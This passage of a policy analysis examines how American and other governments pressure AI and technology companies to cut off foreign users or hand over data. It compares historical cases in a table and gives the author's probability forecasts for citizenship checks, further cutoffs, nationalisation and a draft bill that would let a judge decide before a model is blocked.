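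The Commerce Department runs this programme, and it also issued the June order against Anthropic. The two policies could be consistent if the department sold to allies and restricted rivals, but the June order cut off allies as well. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, told a panel afterwards that the industry was "kind of frozen in place", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

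The State Department has pressed on. Thirty-five countries signed its "Declaration on AI Opportunity", part of Pax Silica, an initiative to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary in charge, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He said it was too early to tell what decisions like the June order would mean for that goal.

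### What other governments are building

The European Commission announced its Technological Sovereignty Package around the time of the June order. According to RUSI, the package includes an open-source strategy with European AI tools and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing infrastructure. The European Parliament and member states must approve the act before it takes effect. In an earlier plan, from 2025, the Commission proposed raising €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If a gigafactory used GB300 chips, it would be roughly comparable to the first two buildings of Stargate UAE.

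In Britain, a coalition including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design the country's "first fully sovereign frontier AI model". It does not appear to have published a budget. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 chips of the H100's generation. Its capacity is roughly 2 percent of what Epoch AI estimates for the Emirati buildings. The coalition will need far more computing capacity than Isambard-AI has to train a model that competes with the best American ones.

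The French company Mistral is Europe's strongest candidate. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and in March 2026 it borrowed about $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 GB300 chips. SAP agreed to put Mistral's models on its business platform, according to TechIntelPro's *SAP partners with French AI firms for sovereign cloud*. But European governments have not been dependable customers. Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* reports that the German government has withdrawn from a project with Mistral and SAP, and that the planned framework contract will not go ahead.

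Germany is funding a cheaper project, Soofi S, a model that companies can run on their own hardware. *AI made in Germany* (2026), an article on a portal that promotes the country abroad, presents it as a way to depend less on American providers. The German government put about €20 million into the project, less than 0.3 percent of the estimated cost of the first two Emirati buildings. That is enough to build a useful model for German offices, but not one that rivals OpenAI's best.

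Many national projects save money by starting from another developer's model weights. Singapore launched a S$70 million language model programme in 2023 and now builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The makers of UlizaLlama, an African model, started from Llama, from the American company Meta. Even the UAE has used Chinese weights since promising to cut its AI ties with China. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen.

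### Interdependence or autonomy

Cost is the best argument for buying from an American company. Few countries can spend billions of dollars on a data centre, and even fewer can also find the researchers to train a leading model. Helberg called the alternative "synchronized mediocrity", and he has a point, since a hospital that rejects the best diagnostic model for the sake of sovereignty may harm patients. Soofi S and the Singaporean models are not close substitutes for OpenAI's newest systems on hard tasks.

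When a company and its host state depend on each other, the state can also gain some influence. OpenAI needs computing capacity and investors, so it has reason to lobby in Washington against an order that would close its Emirati site. This gives the UAE much more influence than a country that buys subscriptions. OpenAI could still lose the argument, since Anthropic faced the June order despite having Amazon and Google as investors.

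Safety testing is a weaker argument for interdependence than it seems. The large American companies employ specialists to look for dangerous abilities, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of their models before release. A small national laboratory would struggle to do as much, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. But a government can test an open model for as long as it likes, while OpenAI decides how much access a government gets to its models. Testing also did not protect foreign users of Fable 5.

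That shutdown is the main argument for autonomy, and guarding against it does not require a country to match OpenAI. If a tax office loses its chatbot, it mostly needs something that can summarise letters and search regulations the next morning, which an older open model can do. Microsoft (2026) now sells a version of its cloud that runs large models on a customer's own machines without an outside connection, so nobody can switch them off remotely. The customer does not receive automatic updates while disconnected.

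Buying from a European company does not fully solve the problem either. In *T Cloud Public for German public administration* (2026), Deutsche Telekom promises public authorities full control over their data, prices that already match those of the large cloud companies, and equivalent functions by the end of the year. But the group dropped Bank Melli when American sanctions returned. Most of the new European projects also run on Nvidia's chips. The American government can refuse licences for future chips, though it can't easily disable those already in Munich or Paris.

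Partial autonomy need not cost much. A ministry that would pay Microsoft €10 million a year at list prices would pay Delos €1.5 million more. If Delos prevented every cutoff, and a cutoff would cost the ministry €50 million, the surcharge would pay for itself at any risk above 3 percent a year. Delos would not prevent every cutoff, so the threshold is higher, although the ministry also gets better data protection. Keeping a tested open model in reserve on a few servers may be a better use of the money, at least for work that doesn't need the best model.

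Some customers already spread the risk across several suppliers. SAP offers more than 70 models on one of its platforms, and its finance chief, Dominik Asam, told Reuters in October 2026 that export controls and the European debate about sovereignty were shaping what clients asked for, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow*. Having several suppliers helps if the US government restricts one company, as it did in June, but much less if all the suppliers are American and the order covers them all.

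## What decided the outcomes, and what to expect next

The table groups the disputes by what the government wanted: refusal of service, user data, a change to a product, work for the state or, with Manus, control of the company. It leaves out the sovereign deployments because no government has yet publicly tested one with a conflicting order.

| Case and demand | States involved | Company's response | What decided it | What affected users got |
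|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, 2012: cut off Iranian banks | US and EU, in agreement | Waited for an EU order, then obeyed | EU law | Most reconnected in 2016 |
| SWIFT, 2018: cut them off again | US against EU | Suspended some banks | Members' need for dollars | Public announcement, no known remedy |
| Telekom, 2018: drop Bank Melli | US against EU | Cancelled the contracts at once | Half the group's turnover in the US | Court-ordered notice period; apparent win in 2022 |
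| Fruehauf, 1965, and Dresser, 1982: stop exports | US against France | French subsidiaries delivered | French administrator; French requisition | Their goods |
| Microsoft, 2025: stop serving the ICC prosecutor | US against the court | Kept serving the court itself | US sanctions | No known remedy; he moved to a Swiss provider |
| Microsoft, 2025: cut off Nayara | EU; customer in India | Cut it off, then reconnected it | Unclear: a Delhi lawsuit or talks with the EU | Service back after eight days |
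| Chinese banks, 2026: stop financing refineries | US against China | Reportedly advised by their regulator to pause new loans | Probably access to dollars | Existing loans continued |
| Anthropic, June 2026: bar foreigners from two models | US; allies complained | Shut both off for everyone | Threat of penalties; no way to check citizenship | No warning or remedy; Fable 5 back after 19 days |
| OpenAI, June 2026: limit GPT-5.6's release | US | Agreed | Probably fear of a similar order | A longer wait |
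| SWIFT, from 2001: payment records | US against Belgium, later the EU | Supplied them secretly | Data centre in Virginia | No notice; weak EU checks from 2010 |
| Microsoft, 2013: e-mail in Dublin | US; Ireland offered a treaty route | Litigated until the law changed | New US statute | Four years' delay |
| OVHcloud, 2024: subscriber records | Canada against France | Refused; contesting charges | Undecided | Nothing known |
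| OpenAI, 2025: keep deleted chats | US court against EU law | Objected but obeyed | The court's authority | Public explanation; normal deletion after four months |
| DeepSeek, 2025: stop sending user data abroad | South Korea | Changed its practices | Access to the Korean market | App back after two months |
| Apple, 2018: store data in China | China | Moved files and keys | Chinese law, sales and factories | Weaker protection, no remedy |
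| Apple, 2025: make encrypted data readable | Britain; US objected | Withdrew the feature locally, then sued | US pressure narrowed the demand; lawsuit undecided | Public notice; feature still closed to new British users |
| Microsoft, 2025: host Israeli phone recordings | Israel, as a customer | Disabled some services | Press reports and staff protests | Nothing for the Palestinians recorded |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026: allow all lawful military uses | US | Anthropic refused and sued; OpenAI agreed, with limits | The Pentagon's choice of suppliers | No limit on surveillance of foreigners |
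| Manus, 2026: undo its sale to Meta | China; American buyer | Had already moved to Singapore | Founders' citizenship and Chinese-developed technology | No known change |

### The home state or the most dangerous state

The American and Chinese governments usually got what they wanted from their own companies. European home states did much worse. In three disputes between a European home state and the United States, over SWIFT's records, SWIFT's Iranian customers and Telekom's phone lines, the company at first did what the United States wanted. Companies therefore seem to obey whichever state can do them the most damage, rather than always obeying their home state. For an American AI company these are the same state, so assuming that it will obey its home state predicts its behaviour fairly well.

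The more accurate rule is useful only if the measure of danger is chosen beforehand, because anyone can pick out the state most dangerous to a company after seeing which state won. One possible measure is a country's share of the company's revenue, plus anything the country controls that the company can't replace, such as access to dollars. By that measure, SWIFT, Telekom and Apple all behaved as expected.

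Anthropic is a counterexample. It risked billions of dollars in revenue by refusing the Pentagon's terms, even though the Pentagon was part of its home government. The French cases are also counterexamples. The US government could hurt the American parents of Fruehauf-France and Dresser France far more than France could, but France won by taking the decision away from the companies.

### When companies sue and when they over-comply

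Companies went to court or formally objected in three of the five disputes over user data, and Apple sued over encryption. In the eight disputes since 2012 over refusing service, no company sued the government that wanted the cutoff. Customers sued instead: Bank Melli, Nayara and, in June 2026, Legion LegalTech. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first responded to the June order by sending senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it.

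The likely reason is that a company can withhold a file while it litigates, but cannot safely keep serving a customer the government has banned. This also explains the main counterexample, Anthropic's two lawsuits over Pentagon measures that the government justified on national security grounds. The government had already cut Anthropic off, so the company had no order left to disobey. SWIFT is the opposite counterexample, since it supplied data for years without going to court.

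Companies over-comply for at least two reasons. One is that they lack time to sort their users, which is why Anthropic shut out Americans when it had only one evening. The other is that the customer is small and the possible penalty is large. Microsoft knew exactly who Nayara was but cut it off before settling whether it had to, and Telekom dropped Bank Melli without any American order. More time helped in both kinds of case. Microsoft reconnected Nayara within days, and the Commerce Department worked out how to readmit institutions without checking each employee's citizenship.

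Another government's support has rarely helped a company unless that government could threaten something of similar value. Letters from two French ministries did not help OVHcloud in Ontario, while American pressure apparently led Britain to narrow its demand on Apple. Fruehauf and Dresser are again the exceptions. Support can also be limited to protecting the government's own citizens, as Apple found once Britain stopped demanding Americans' data.

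### Secret orders and quiet refusals

All these cases became public because someone leaked them, sued, or announced the demand, or because a service visibly stopped. Outsiders learn nothing if a company quietly obeys a surveillance directive, or if it quietly refuses a request and the official gives up. Even a public order can come with little explanation. Anthropic said the June directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026).

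Nobody outside the companies and governments can tell how often companies give in, because some demands never become public. Suppose governments make 100 demands, ten become public, and companies give in to seven of those. The compliance rate among public demands is 70 percent. If companies also gave in to 80 of the 90 hidden demands, the true rate is 87 percent. If they talked officials out of half of the hidden demands and gave in to the rest, it is 52 percent.

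Police requests are an exception because companies count them. But we can infer little about informal pressure from OpenAI's high rate of disclosure, because a company can refuse a request made by phone much more easily than a warrant.

The missing cases probably also distort the comparison between demands for data and cutoffs. A company can hand over user data without anyone noticing, but it can hardly hide the withdrawal of a popular model. The table therefore likely exaggerates how often companies resist demands for user data.

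### How AI differs from payments, e-mail and phones

Central hosting makes a cutoff faster and more complete than most earlier cutoffs. When a company withdraws a hosted model from a country, customers there lose it at once and have no older copy to fall back on, whereas an iPhone keeps working if Apple stops selling iPhones there.

AI models also become outdated quickly. Microsoft spent more than four years in court over the Dublin e-mails, and the messages were still useful evidence at the end. If a company won the right to export a model after four years in court, few customers would still want that model. This makes negotiation more attractive than litigation, even for a company with a good case.

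Governments can also find a plausible security reason to restrict almost any leading model, because the same system that writes an invoice can find a flaw in a bank's software. They cannot make that argument about an e-mail account, and they had to justify sanctions on Iranian banks by what the banks' owners did.

The fourth difference is that AI companies need an unusual amount from their home government. By early 2026 Anthropic had long-term commitments of more than $417 billion, including 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated computing capacity, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. That capacity requires chips and power plants, and officials can speed up or delay permits for both. In its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), Anthropic warns that it could face selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions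 for its staff, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Antitrust officials could also examine its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

The list of risks in the prospectus shows how many ways Washington could pressure Anthropic without having to argue that using a model is an export. It doesn't indicate how likely any of them is, because lawyers put every danger they can think of into a prospectus to protect the company from later lawsuits.

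### Nationality checks and early access for allies

The likelihoods that follow are rough judgements based on few cases. They run to the end of 2028 unless another date is given.

There is about a 75 percent chance that at least one of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will require some customers to declare or prove their citizenship before using its most capable model. Anthropic lost its American users in June because it could not identify them, and its competitors saw this. Anthropic has already changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship data. Zhou reports that Anthropic's prospectus also warns that people of certain nationalities may need authorisation to access some technology or source code, even inside the United States.

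The main reason for doubt is that officials may prefer to sort customers by company ownership, as the November chip rule does. Citizenship checks for all users of free chatbots are less likely, at perhaps 15 percent, because they would drive away users and be expensive to run. The forecast will be wrong if, at the end of 2028, all three companies still supply every model, including those for cybersecurity, without asking about citizenship.

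There is also about a 70 percent chance that a leading American developer will give a new model to American and selected allied organisations at least a month before its general release. GPT-5.6 and Project Glasswing are recent precedents for limiting access to an approved list. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further by sorting countries into three groups for access to chips, with 18 close allies in the most favoured group.

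This arrangement suits the US government because it lets officials restrict a dangerous model without a legal fight and answer the complaints allies made in June. A published list of favoured countries is less likely, at about 30 percent, since officials have more freedom without one. The forecast is wrong if the early lists through 2028 contain only American organisations, or if developers release every leading model everywhere at once.

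### The chance of another cutoff

A second public order cutting off foreigners' access to an American model already in service is about 35 percent likely within two years. There has been one such order in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, or 0.25 a year. If orders arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in two years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. That figure is only a starting point, because one event is a very weak basis for a rate.

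More capable models should raise the figure, because they will give officials more reason to worry. Early testing and staggered releases should lower it by somewhat more, because they let the government act before people abroad start using the service. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that similar restrictions could follow, and Zhou notes the warning that they could last longer or cover more models.

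Nationality checks would make a cutoff easier because American customers would keep their access. A second order in 2027 would suggest that the June order began a regular practice and that the 35 percent estimate was much too low.

### Blocking laws and limits on surveillance

The European Union could respond by forbidding companies to obey foreign orders to stop providing AI to Europeans. It probably won't do so by the end of 2029 (the chance is about 10 percent). The precedent is its blocking statute, which did not stop Telekom from cutting off Bank Melli, and a rule for AI would be even harder to enforce while the models' weights stay in America. This forecast will be wrong if the EU adopts such a rule or adds American AI restrictions to the statute's annex by then.

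European governments are more likely to ask for protection against a cutoff when they buy AI. A contract could require advance notice where the law allows it, a substitute model, or a copy of the weights that a third party would release in an emergency. Microsoft's arrangement with Delos is a precedent for the cloud software that AI runs on. China already has blocking rules, but they would help little against a cutoff from ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them there.

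American surveillance limits are even less likely to change. I see about a 5 percent chance that, by the end of 2029, an American AI company will publish a US military contract that protects allied citizens from mass surveillance on the same terms as Americans. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic partly over a limit that protected only Americans, so a company that asked for more would risk its contract.

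An ally might achieve more by bargaining with Washington directly. The EU made privacy rights for its citizens a condition of an agreement on police data, so in 2016 Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act, which gave citizens of approved countries some rights under American privacy law. An ally could make a similar demand in return for data or the use of its territory, but none is known to have done so over AI contracts. A published clause covering the citizens of even one ally would prove the forecast wrong.

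### More police requests for chats

Police will almost certainly ask for more chats, because investigators learn from each other's cases and courts already know how to issue warrants for e-mail. OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the next six months, an increase of 95 percent. There is about an 80 percent chance that it will report more than 500 for the first half of 2028, which would take growth of only 36 percent every six months. The forecast will be wrong if OpenAI reports 500 or fewer, unless it has changed how it counts requests.

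### What foreign customers can change

Foreign revenue gives AI companies a reason to resist some government demands. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Its total revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, so about $1.5 billion came from abroad. Apple relied more on foreign customers in 2017, when they accounted for nearly two thirds of its sales.

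Anthropic has grown much larger since then. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts its annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in July 2026. If a third of that came from abroad, foreign customers were paying about $59 million a day. If they had all stopped paying for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic would have lost about $1.1 billion. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because its other models kept working.

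Foreign customers also have trouble acting together, because their third of Anthropic's sales is spread over many countries. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of the company's 2025 sales, presumably including some of the foreign sales, and 龙 reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of revenue. The US government can therefore put nearly half of Anthropic's sales at risk by pressing two American partners.

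Customers can still leave, and most of Anthropic's large ones have no long-term contract. The company warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead buyers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such pressure will more likely improve the terms of sale than lead companies to resist their home governments, though believers in market discipline expect resistance. There is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the three big American developers will promise foreign business customers a refund or a substitute model after a government cutoff, and about a 5 percent chance that one will openly defy a signed order to keep those customers. A single open refusal would show that foreign business matters much more than assumed here.

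Anthropic's new shareholders could not easily make it fight the US government or give in to it, whether they worry about foreign sales or about how the government will react. Under the share structure in its prospectus, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will choose a majority of the directors.

### Nationalisation

A government that considers these models vital to national security might decide to own them. Nolan counts possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus, and Hegseth's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act was a step towards it. American presidents have taken over private companies before. President Wilson's government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them in 1920. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, but the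 Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress to do so.

The US government is very unlikely to fully nationalise a leading American AI company by the end of 2029, with a probability of about 2 percent. Nationalisation would be expensive, because the constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes, and press coverage of Anthropic's listing has discussed a value of $2 trillion. The government has also obtained early access, a delayed release and a shutdown from companies it does not own. This forecast would be wrong if a law or presidential order transferred majority control of a leading company to the state.

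Partial measures are much more plausible. There is about a 20 percent chance that the US government will take a stake in a leading AI developer or use the Defense Production Act to compel one to supply a model. In August 2025 the government agreed to take roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Even a minority stake would give foreign customers reason to doubt a company's promise to challenge the US government on their behalf.

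### A court test before the government blocks a model

Congress could instead require the government to prove its case before blocking a model. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could halt the release or use of a model only where there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

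Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The June order would probably have failed this test. The government would have had to persuade a judge that the bypass found by Amazon's researchers made a huge cyberattack imminent, and the known evidence fell well short of that. Foreigners would probably have kept access to Fable 5 while the judge considered the case. But the test would protect them only if the bill also stopped the Commerce Department from using is-informed letters for the same purpose, since those letters don't need a judge's approval.

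Safety advocates criticized the draft for making dangerous models harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim also argues that blocking a model could become legally harder than it is today, which is probably right, given that one official stopped two models in an evening. The draft's weakest point is the word "imminent", because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous well before anyone can prove that an attack is near. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a test that would have protected it in June. The company has said it will revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

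There is about a 15 percent chance that Congress will require a judge's approval before the government can block a commercial AI model. The White House has little reason to give up a power that worked in June, and safety groups will resist a high threshold. Even the remote access bill, which would expand the government's powers, had passed only the House by mid-November. If Congress did require a judge's approval, and the requirement also covered export control letters, it would protect foreign users much better than any company has promised to.
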